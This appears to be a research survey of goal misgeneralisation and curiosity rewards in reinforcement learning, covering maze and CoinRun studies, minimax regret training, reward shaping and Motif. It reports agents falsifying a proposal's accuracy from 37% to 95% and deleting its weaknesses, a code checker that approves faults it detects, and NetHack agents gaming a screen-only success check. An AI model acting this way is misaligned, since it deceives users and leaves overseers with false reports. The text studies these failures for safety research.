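G is the goal, ξ is the observed trajectory and Z is the policy that the goal leads to. The first term on the right comes from different goals that lead to the same policy, and the second from different policies that happen to produce the same trajectory. If four equally likely goals lead to only two policies, with two goals per policy, then perfect observation reduces the uncertainty about the goal from two bits to one, but can't reduce it further.

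In the original training mazes, "reach the exit" and "reach the north-east corner" are two such goals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Let U be the training objective, Ũ another objective and S the set of conditions used in training. The environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, in every condition in S, exactly the same policies are best for U and for Ũ. The two objectives diverge substantially if, in some other condition, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. An agent misgeneralises if it is optimal for U throughout S but, in new conditions, is optimal for such an Ũ and very bad for U.

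Friedl and colleagues prove that if the environment is ambiguous between two objectives, U and Ũ, that diverge substantially, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then the method may produce one that misgeneralises. An agent that always does what is best for Ũ is also optimal for U in every training condition, so training does not rule it out.

This partly answers the sceptic. U and Ũ describe the same behaviour in training but imply different behaviour in other conditions, so a claim that an agent pursues one of them can turn out false. "Move right" and "move to the wall" both fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour until the researchers made the wall permeable, after which only one still did. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly aims at prediction. It covers agents from more than 100 training procedures,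 some with several stages, tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and examines how well their behaviour can be predicted from their training.

The theorem shows that misgeneralisation is possible but not how likely it is, and real learning algorithms favour some solutions over others. It also applies only when the two objectives match perfectly in training. Agents still learned proxies without a perfect match in Keys and Chests and in the mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere in a region. The definition does not refer to what happens inside the agent.

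*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five area. In about 5,000 new mazes that forced a choice between the cheese and the corner, the network went to the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three measurements of how far the cheese was from the corner and from the point where the paths divided predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby. The agent therefore seems to pursue different goals in different circumstances, and saying that it goes to the corner is too simple.

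About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity followed the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move where the paths divided in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network often made the agent ignore the real cheese and walk to the part of the maze corresponding to that value.

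These interventions are better evidence than observation because they changed only the inside of the network and left the maze the same. They suggest that the network contains something like an adjustable target, separate from its skill at finding routes. But the target that Mini and colleagues found is the cheese, the intended goal. They did not find a similar target for the corner, the misgeneralised goal. Their edits also could not send the agent everywhere, and moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

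*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that looking inside an agent can settle the matter in general. Different systems can pursue cheese by completely different mechanisms, and one system can contain several. A goal may also depend partly on the environment and so have no complete representation anywhere in the agent. The attraction to the corner could be an example, since a network with a slight preference for moving up and right would reach the corner of most mazes without representing it. Calling the corner its goal would still help to predict where it goes, but the network would have no representation of the corner for an engineer to find and edit.

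### Evidence from language models

Language models can misgeneralise from examples in a prompt, without further training. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model, with examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression after asking the user for the value of any unknown variable. When a new expression had no unknowns, Gopher often asked a redundant question before answering. It seems to have picked up the goal of asking something first. This fits the definition, but a model that copies the pattern of its examples would do the same, and it isn't obvious that "goal" is the right word for that. Shah and colleagues mention that language models still look competent in some ways in unusual situations, but that it was hard to attribute any simple goal to the models.

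*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for goals inside a language model that navigates a grid towards a given square. The researchers could decode a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. When the model reasoned before acting, its internal activity shifted from encoding positions to encoding the next move. The experiment shows that a language model can represent an assigned goal, but it did not test whether training had given the model a different one.

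Agents that operate a computer provide more worrying examples, although their cause is less clear. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent using GPT-5 that was vaguely instructed to make sure a proposal was accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. An agent using GPT-4.1, asked to share notes with someone the user hardly knew, left the default setting of full access in place. Both agents competently did something the user would not have wanted. But calling this goal misgeneralisation requires knowing how the training reward would have scored such behaviour. If raters had tended to reward finished tasks without checking how the model finished them, the fault would lie in the reward.

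Friedl and colleagues describe a case in which the two explanations are easier to separate. A developer trains a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer checks its answers. The model could learn to report what it believes about the code or to predict what the engineer will say. If the engineer's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, the failure is reward misspecification, because predicting the engineer earns more reward and a fully capable model will learn to do it. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, both strategies earn the same reward and give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to detect. A model that then labels the code correct, despite having evidence of the fault, has misgeneralised.

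## Whether wider exploration prevents goal misgeneralisation

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. A curious agent might seem less likely to make this mistake because it sees more of its environment. The argument is that a proxy goal survives training because agents rarely encounter distinguishing situations, in which pursuing the proxy does badly by the intended objective. On this argument, curiosity leads agents to rare situations, and the reward there corrects the goal.

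Good evidence supports the claim about rarity. The other two steps are weaker, because a curious agent often can't reach the situations that matter, and the reward may be wrong when it does reach them.

### How a proxy passes training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses rarity mathematically. An agent trains on many levels, such as mazes with different layouts. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended objective, so training on it never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended objective by more than a set amount, C. Mazes with the exit in the usual corner are non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the exit elsewhere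 are distinguishing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average return over the training levels. It rarely finds the exact maximum, so suppose it accepts any policy within ε of it. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards, with all returns between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if

α ≤ ε

then training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level and, after training, loses more than βC by the intended objective.

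For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 training levels are distinguishing and an average shortfall of up to 0.02 is acceptable in training. A policy that pursues only the proxy gets the best possible return on the other 990 levels. Even if it gets no return on the 10 distinguishing levels, its average shortfall is at most 0.01, which is acceptable. If 90% of levels after training are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.9 on each, its average loss is more than 0.81.

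This theorem, like Friedl and colleagues', shows that such a policy can pass, but not that a real algorithm will find it.

### Training for the worst level

Averages hide the problem because they weight each loss by how often it occurs. In the example, losing 0.9 on 1% of levels costs only 0.009. An alternative is to judge a policy by its regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets there:

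regret(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the policy, θ is the level and V* is the best possible return. Minimax regret training aims to minimise the policy's largest regret on any level or mix of levels.

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of this minimum falls at most 0.02 short of the best return on every level, and so at most 0.02 short on average, however common distinguishing levels become. The proxy policy from the example does not meet this bound, because its regret exceeds 0.9 on the levels that rarely appeared in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels is within ε of minimax regret.

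The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose two levels look the same, but the exit is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. The best the agent can do is pick a door at random, which leaves a regret of about 0.5 in each level. Minimax training reduces only the largest regret, so it doesn't reduce regret in other levels once it is below 0.5. The agent could therefore keep pursuing a proxy goal that leaves a regret of 0.4 in those levels.

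Using regret rather than low return also matters. In an unsolvable maze every policy gets zero return, which is the lowest possible, but the regret is also zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the levels with the lowest returns, most training mixes produced a collection of mazes that was about 80% unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The agents didn't learn to perform well even in ordinary levels.

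Because no one can search every possible maze for the one with the highest regret, researchers use adversarial environment design, in which a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing training levels on which the agent currently does badly compared with what is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it keeps, for example by adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point.

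### Three gridworlds

They trained agents in three environments based on those of Langosco and colleagues, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with only distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate share at which agents trained on the ordinary mix stopped misgeneralising.

| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed with ordinary training |
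|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on the usual levels. On the distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use. They had therefore kept their skills but applied them to the proxy.

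In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method avoided goal misgeneralisation when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The best version combined ACCEL with a program that calculated the highest possible return exactly. It was robust in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

In Cheese on a Dish, with one distinguishing level in 1,000, misgeneralisation gradually disappeared as ordinary training continued past 200 million steps. But when such levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training left agents less robust than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

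The experiments also show that when situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended objective are rare, the danger is greatest if the proxy is also easier to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the proxy easier to learn. When they gave it one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

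### Where regret-based training still failed

The theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst level, but the actual adversaries could not always do so. Prioritised replay can keep only levels it has sampled, so it cannot help if the training mix contains no distinguishing levels. ACCEL had the same limit in the main experiments, because its changes to levels never separated the cheese from the corner or dish, or altered the numbers of keys and chests. Most versions therefore failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough.

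When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL make those changes too, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even though the original training mix contained no distinguishing levels. The designer didn't have to identify the proxy in advance, but still had to write a level editor that could move the cheese. Someone who never considered that the cheese might move could easily leave that option out.

Estimating regret caused a different failure. Outside simple environments, nobody knows the best possible return on a level, so one method used the highest return the agent had achieved there. Suppose a Keys and Chests level could yield 2.8, the agent usually gets 1.5 and its best attempt earned 1.6. Its true regret is 1.3, but the estimate is 0.1, so the adversary will probably discard a level on which the agent needs much more training. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary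 training. The distinguishing levels contained so few chests that high returns were especially hard to reach by chance.

Wider exploration might help, because an agent that tried more sequences of keys and chests would sometimes get a higher return, which would make the estimate more accurate. As a related remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best possible return, but they didn't test it.

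One test used a single maze with the cheese moved to 122 different positions. More advanced methods and a higher share of distinguishing levels generally led to success in more positions, but some agents that did well in most of the maze still failed when the cheese was in certain squares.

### Exploring a level doesn't change it

The adversary changes which levels the agent trains on. A curiosity reward usually affects only what the agent does after a level has begun.

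Suppose the coin is always at the right-hand end in training. A curious agent might visit every platform and examine every enemy, but the coin will always be to its right. "Go right" and "get the coin" always require moving in the same direction, so no amount of exploration can distinguish the two goals. The agent would need a level with the coin somewhere else, and it can't move the coin itself. This is the goal-environment ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe.

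The same can be true when the agent changes its surroundings. A typical Keys and Chests level starts with seven more chests than keys. Opening a chest removes one chest and uses up one key, so the difference stays at seven whatever the agent does. However long the agent explores such a level, it will never have more keys than chests.

Exploration can break other misleading patterns, however. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one of the four arms and has to reach the centre. In training, each starting arm has its own background colour, so an agent that sees only successful routes can learn to choose its move by colour. But if the agent also moves from the end of one arm to the next, the background stays the same while the best move changes, which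 shows that colour isn't a reliable guide.

A standard agent learned all four training levels perfectly but failed when the background was white. An agent that also learned from the other arms generalised to the new colour. Exploration can break a pattern that holds only along the routes of a successful agent, like that between colour and the best move, but not one that holds in every situation the agent can reach, like that between the coin and the end of the level.

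Curiosity might also help when a few training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always runs to the corner never touches the cheese in those levels, so it gets zero reward and has nothing to learn from. An agent that looks around will sometimes find the cheese and be rewarded. This would make each distinguishing level more useful without making such levels more common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't compare agents that explored by different amounts, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

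A designer could instead apply something like curiosity to the choice of levels, by generating the most varied levels possible or the levels the agent can learn most from. Methods of both kinds exist, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that nobody had yet studied them in connection with goal misgeneralisation.

### What the generalisation studies measured

Several studies have found that agents that explore more do better in new environments. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and gets a reward for reaching another. In the test, it starts in a third corner, but the rewarded corner stays the same.

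In one experiment, one agent explored by sometimes choosing a random action, while another had a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Both soon found the best route in training. When tested from a new starting point, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the other did much worse. Each agent kept a separate table entry for every square and action, so it couldn't transfer what it had learned between similar-looking squares. The bonus helped because it had led the agent during training to squares that it needed only in the test.

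The reward stayed in the same corner throughout, so an agent could get a perfect test score by learning either "go to the reward" or "go to that corner". The random explorer failed from a lack of skill, because it hadn't learned the way there. The experiment therefore can't show whether exploration would have helped if the reward had moved.

Jiang and colleagues then built a method called EDE, which explores where several estimates of future reward disagree and ignores uncertainty that more experience wouldn't remove. It runs many copies of the agent with different amounts of exploration, so some keep exploring after others have largely stopped. On unfamiliar Procgen levels, its median score was almost three times that of the method it was built on. In *Crafter*, changing only the exploration method raised an agent's score from 4.3% to 11.7%.

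These gains in reward are large, but they were measured on levels of the same kind as those in training. In standard CoinRun, one of these games, the coin is always at the far end, so an agent that just learned to run right more skilfully would score better in both training and testing. *Crafter* generates a new world for each attempt, but Jiang and colleagues note that it doesn't test generalisation to new environments.

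Weltevrede and colleagues found that the amount of exploration alone doesn't explain the gains. Their method, Explore-Go, starts each training attempt with a randomly long period of exploration. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it has ended up, and only this part trains its task policy. They trained agents on 200 layouts of a grid of four connected rooms and tested them on 200 others, repeating this 20 times.

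An agent that kept exploring throughout training saw more combinations of situations and actions than the Explore-Go agent, but it did worse on the new layouts and its estimates of future reward were less accurate. An exploring agent often leaves a situation without finding out what its usual policy would have achieved there, so it has to guess, and learning from wrong guesses can create new misleading patterns. Increasing the standard agent's curiosity weight from 0.01 to 0.5 also made its experience more varied but did not improve its estimates, and it generalised less well than Explore-Go.

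Explore-Go also did better in a three-dimensional labyrinth that the agent saw in first person. But an earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), reports gains in only some environments. It also notes that an inefficient explorer wastes much of the agent's experience.

These experiments also measured skill. In the four rooms, the rewarded location already varied between training layouts, so an agent that always went to the same place would have failed in training. In the cross-shaped grid, the agent that relied on colour had learned a rule for choosing moves that didn't cover white, so it didn't competently pursue something else when the background turned white. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a faulty device than to an agent with the wrong goal.

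To measure goals, researchers would need to train agents with and without curiosity while the coin stayed at the end of the level, then move the coin and record where each agent went. They could repeat this with the coin moved in 1% of the training levels, where curiosity has a better chance of helping. Neither group did this. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* examines goals, and notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages affects them. This matters for any plan to let an agent explore first and learn its task afterwards.

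### Whether the reward is right in rare situations

Even if an agent reaches situations that distinguish the intended goal from others, training there will correct its goal only if the reward matches the intended objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it does, but acknowledge that reward functions may be least reliable in such unusual situations.

Suppose the exit is in the north-east corner of every ordinary maze, so the designer writes a program that rewards the agent for reaching that corner. When the exit is elsewhere, the program still rewards going to the corner. Exploring such mazes would then strengthen the wrong goal, and regret-based training would strengthen it further. An agent that correctly went to the exit would get no reward and have high regret, so the adversary would choose more of these mazes until the agent learned to go to the corner. The theorem would still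 hold, but for the programmed reward rather than the one the designer intended.

Such errors are hard to avoid when people supply the reward. In Friedl and colleagues' code-checking case, the model can learn either to report what it believes about the code or to predict what the engineer will say. The two strategies give different answers only on code whose faults the engineer can't detect. If the developer adds such code to the training data and the engineer approves it, predicting the engineer's answer earns more reward. The extra coverage then replaces a risk of goal misgeneralisation with reward misspecification.

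The agent might do better to treat its objective as uncertain in rare situations and act cautiously. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose this for future work.

### Feedback and asking for help

Even if training can't cover a distinguishing situation, it might be possible to anticipate it. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 for this. They trained an agent in the maze game for 50 million steps with the cheese in or near the upper right corner, then gave GPT-4 a description of the task and examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's response included the possibility that the agent could be learning the cheese's location rather than the cheese itself.

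They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare pairs of attempts. GPT-4 tended to prefer the second attempt, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a new reward function on these preferences and used it to train the agent for another 25 million steps, only in the original mazes.

The experiments covered ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The new reward improved performance in fully random mazes for seven of them and made little difference for the other three. It didn't help when the cheese was always in the corner, because it could penalise an agent for going to the corner only when the cheese was elsewhere. Good feedback still needs situations in which seeking the cheese and seeking the corner lead to different behaviour.

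Another option is for the agent to ask for help after training, when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun with several methods for deciding when to ask a supervisor. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but with the methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake.

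The likely reason is that the agent's internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all. An agent that ignores the coin can't recognise a coin in the wrong place as unfamiliar. Other CoinRun agents may differ, since the coin seemed to have a weak influence on the one that Langosco and colleagues trained.

A curiosity reward could have the same blind spot if it used the agent's own features to measure novelty. The action-related features of Pathak and colleagues, for instance, might well leave out a coin that stays still until the agent touches it. If they did, moving the coin wouldn't make the level seem new, and the agent would get no extra reward for investigating it.

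## How an intrinsic reward changes the behaviour that training favours

A curiosity reward changes the behaviour that training favours, as well as what the agent gets to see. An agent trained on the sum of a task reward and a curiosity bonus learns to maximise the sum, and the best policy for the sum may not be the best one for the task. Depending on the agent and its environment, adding the bonus can ruin the agent's performance or greatly improve it.

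### When the bonus is worth more than the task

Suppose an agent starts beside a screen of random pixels, with an exit five steps away. Reaching the exit pays 10 on the fifth step and ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, going straight there is worth

10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56

The agent can also stay at the screen and collect a bonus of β at every step, forever:

β + 0.9β + 0.81β + … = β / (1 − 0.9) = 10β

The best policy goes straight to the exit if β is below 0.656, but watches the screen forever and never finishes the task if β is above 0.656. Watching for a while before leaving can't be better than both, because its value is a weighted average of 6.56, the value of leaving immediately, and 10β, the value of watching forever.

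The threshold for β depends on where the agent receives the bonus and on the discount factor γ. If the agent also received the bonus at every step on the way to the exit, β would have to exceed 1.11 for it to stay at the screen. If it receives the bonus only at the screen but γ is 0.99, the exit is worth 9.61 and the endless bonus is worth 100β, so any β above 0.096 keeps it there. Long tasks need a high discount factor, which also makes an endless bonus more distracting.

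The blog post *Goal Hijacking* describes the same trade-off in general terms. It notes that a large enough task reward would always outweigh the bonus, because the total bonus has a limit, but that in practice β may be too high or the bonus too easy to collect. Even without noise, a very large world could keep providing the bonus by offering new places to visit for longer than any task takes.

Suppose instead that the bonus fades, so that the agent gets 1/√N for its Nth look at the screen. Delaying the exit by one step loses the agent 10% of 6.56, or 0.656, so it should stay only while the next bonus is larger than that. The first three bonuses are 1, 0.71 and 0.58, so under the best policy the agent watches for two steps and then leaves. If the count carries over between episodes, the agent goes straight to the exit from the second episode onwards, and the best policy for the sum is again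 the best policy for the task. If the count resets each episode, as it does for part of the reward in Never Give Up, the agent wastes two steps in every episode, however long it trains.

A bonus for prediction error would not fade at this screen. Caron and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer bonuses for information gain, since a bonus that persists can pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task. Once a bonus fades, training again favours the best policy for the task, but an agent that has spent most of its training at the screen may still know nothing about the exit.

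### Bonuses that cancel out

The same problem affects rewards that designers add as hints. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal but instead rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might reflect how close the state seems to be to the goal. The agent's extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

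F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. The agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so the intermediate terms cancel. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best.

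For example, suppose square A has a potential of 2 and square B a potential of 3, with γ at 0.9. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.7 and moving back gives −1.2, for a discounted total of −0.38. Staying at A for two steps gives −0.2 each time, which also comes to −0.38 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth.

This also fixes the problem in the six-by-six maze, where the designer rewarded the agent for getting closer to the exit. Entering a dead end ends the attempt, so the agent loses the potential it has built up. It loses the same amount when it reaches the exit, so the only difference in reward between the two outcomes is the exit's own reward of 1.

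Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the task reward, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other bonuses may still be harmless, but without that knowledge there is no guarantee.

Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't meet the condition for potential-based shaping. A count bonus is never negative, so an agent that goes from A to B and back always earns something. The bonus also depends on how often the agent has visited a state, while a potential depends only on the state. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning: A Brief Introduction* (2022) acknowledges that intrinsic rewards may change the best policy for this reason, but cites extensive experiments in which they helped agents explore and learn better policies.

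A potential-based shaping reward can give an agent a useful hint, but not a lasting reason to explore. Singh and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora that adding such a reward is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates. Learning eventually overwrites these estimates.

### When a different reward works better

Some agents need a lasting reason to explore. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors on a three-by-three grid. Only one worm exists at a time, at the far end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square.

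The bird learns a model of the grid and replans at every step, but the model makes predictions from the current observation alone. It therefore does not account for which corridors the bird has just checked, and it predicts worms in places where the bird has found them before. The researchers counted the worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps and averaged the count over 200 random sequences of worm positions.

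| Reward the bird learned from | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating, 0 otherwise | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found in the search | 408.7 |

Rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck and did far worse than a bird moving at random. The best reward was

r = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same square. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from the second term, while repeating it after 100 steps earns 0.98. The bird is thus paid much more for doing something it hasn't done lately than for eating, and it eats over 370 times as many worms as a result.

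This bonus never runs out, because it recovers whenever the bird stays away from a place. An endless bonus stopped the agent in the screen example from finishing its task, but here it makes up for a bad model by keeping the bird moving between corridors. A potential-based reward couldn't do this, since it would leave the bird with the preferences that got it stuck.

Singh and colleagues chose the winning reward by counting worms eaten, and a reward only for eating was among the candidates, so the winner could hardly have done worse. The result therefore doesn't show that curiosity generally beats the true reward. A designer who can't measure success on the task can't run this search. In their other experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and the reward had to balance opening boxes against eating. Some reward functions kept the boxes open more often than the best one did, but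 the agent then didn't take the time to eat. A reward that compensates for one agent's limitations may also be wrong for an agent with a better memory.

### Motif and the hallucinated oracle

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a combination of two rewards to train agents to play *NetHack*, a game in which the player explores a dungeon whose levels differ every time. The game describes many events in short messages, such as "The door opens." A language model, Llama 2, compared pairs of these messages and picked the one that suggested better play. The researchers trained a reward function on these choices and used it as the intrinsic reward.

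The reward is intrinsic only in a loose sense, because it reflects a language model's assessment of good play, but it does fade with repetition. Klissarov and colleagues divide the agent's reward for a message by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, so a second appearance earns an eighth as much as the first. When they removed this division, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to use objects that the software didn't let them use.

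Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on the score killed the pet that accompanies the player in 99.4% of games, because this earns points. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward killed it in 33.4% of games, although this figure varied widely between runs. Training on both rewards raised the score further.

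A harder task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on the task reward alone made no meaningful progress. Agents trained on both the task reward and the intrinsic reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it and waited for it to look like the oracle. This counted as completing the task because the check for success used only what appeared on the screen.

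Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards lead to good behaviour separately and bad behaviour together. The term fits what they observed, but it suggests that the task reward was sound on its own, when its check was always open to this trick. Agents trained on the task reward alone weren't good enough at the game to exploit it. Agents that also received the intrinsic reward could exploit it because they had learned to survive and fight. The intrinsic reward didn't simply outweigh the task reward, because the trick also earned the task reward, which had 100 times the weight in this experiment.

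Small changes affected which solution the agents found. When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, agents went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. A designer who tried only that wording might never have learned that the check was faulty.

### Misspecified reward or misgeneralised goal

Whether these are cases of reward misspecification or goal misgeneralisation depends on which reward counts as the one the designer intended. If the reward for the exit is the intended reward and the bonus is only a training aid, the agent that never leaves the screen appears to have a correct reward but a wrong goal, which sounds like goal misgeneralisation. If the reward is the sum of the two, the reward itself favours staying at the screen, which is reward misspecification. If the designer wanted the agent to maximise that sum, staying at the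 screen is not a failure.

The agent's behaviour is better judged against the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus, because the agent learned from that sum. Staying at the screen earned more total reward during training than leaving did, so the reward was misspecified. The agent also neglects the exit from the start, not only in a new situation. *Goal Hijacking* treats the failure as separate from the exploitation of a flawed reward, since the bonus may be working as planned. But the designer also chose the bonus's weight, and set it too high.

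In Motif, the fault is in the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues describe the agent as misaligned with respect to that reward, but it collected the reward far more often than agents trained on the task reward alone. The agent failed only if the designer wanted it to find the real oracle, and in that case the check that gave the reward was misspecified, because it accepted an illusion.

A small change turns the first example into a case of goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the screen is beside the exit throughout training, so that the same policy is best for both the task reward and the sum of task reward and bonus. After training, the designer moves the screen and switches off the bonus, and the agent walks past the exit to reach the screen. The training reward never favoured this over taking the exit, so the agent must have learned the wrong goal.

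### Fading bonuses and separate policies

The simplest remedy is to reduce β to zero during training. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proposed a version called PIES, which shrinks the bonus by a fixed amount at each update. Once β reaches zero, the agent learns from the task reward alone, so the bonus can no longer bias it.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested PIES on *Montezuma's Revenge* with random network distillation (RND) as the bonus, which they phased out by the middle of training. The agent did well at first because the bonus had shrunk below its usual weight of 1. Another of their methods also learned faster when they halved that weight. But the PIES agent got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero and never recovered, apparently because it still needed the bonus in a game where rewards are so rare.

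Another solution is to have one policy explore while another learns the task. Plan2Explore does this, and so in effect does Never Give Up, whose network can act with the bonus weight β set to zero. The bonus then affects which experience the agent collects but not what the task policy is trained to maximise. The drawback is that the agent has to guess the value of situations that the exploring policy leaves too soon, as happened in Weltevrede and colleagues' experiments.

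### Curiosity under a constraint

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, start from the observation that no single β suits every game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with an RND bonus did much better than one trained on the score alone. In *James Bond*, it did much worse. Their method, EIPO, looks for the policy that

maximises the return from the sum, provided that its task return equals the best possible task return

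Under this rule, the curiosity reward can only affect the choice between policies that are equally good at the task. Since nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. It multiplies the task reward by 1 + α, raising α when the curious policy's task return is below the standard and lowering α when it is above.

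In the example with the screen, if β is 1, staying is worth 10 and the exit is worth 6.56(1 + α), so the agent leaves once α exceeds about 0.52. But this works only if the task policy has found the exit. If neither policy has found it, both have a task return of zero, the constraint appears to hold, and α doesn't change. Keeping α unchanged is useful when the agent still needs to explore, but it gives the agent no reason to leave a noisy screen. However, the policies take turns collecting experience and learn from each other's, so a discovery by the curious policy can improve the standard set by the task policy.

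EIPO matched the better of the two ordinary methods in both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *James Bond*, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. They do not guarantee that the trained agent will learn the best policy for the task. The calculations assume that the two policies remain similar, and the standard is only as good as the task policy.

### Making a curiosity reward cancel out

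Some researchers have tried to extend the guarantee of potential-based shaping to curiosity rewards. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced PBIM, which lets the agent collect any intrinsic reward during an episode and cancels it on the last step. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalised this to GRM, which can cancel each bonus after a delay that the designer chooses. In both methods the bonuses add up to nothing over the whole episode, so they can't change which policy is best.

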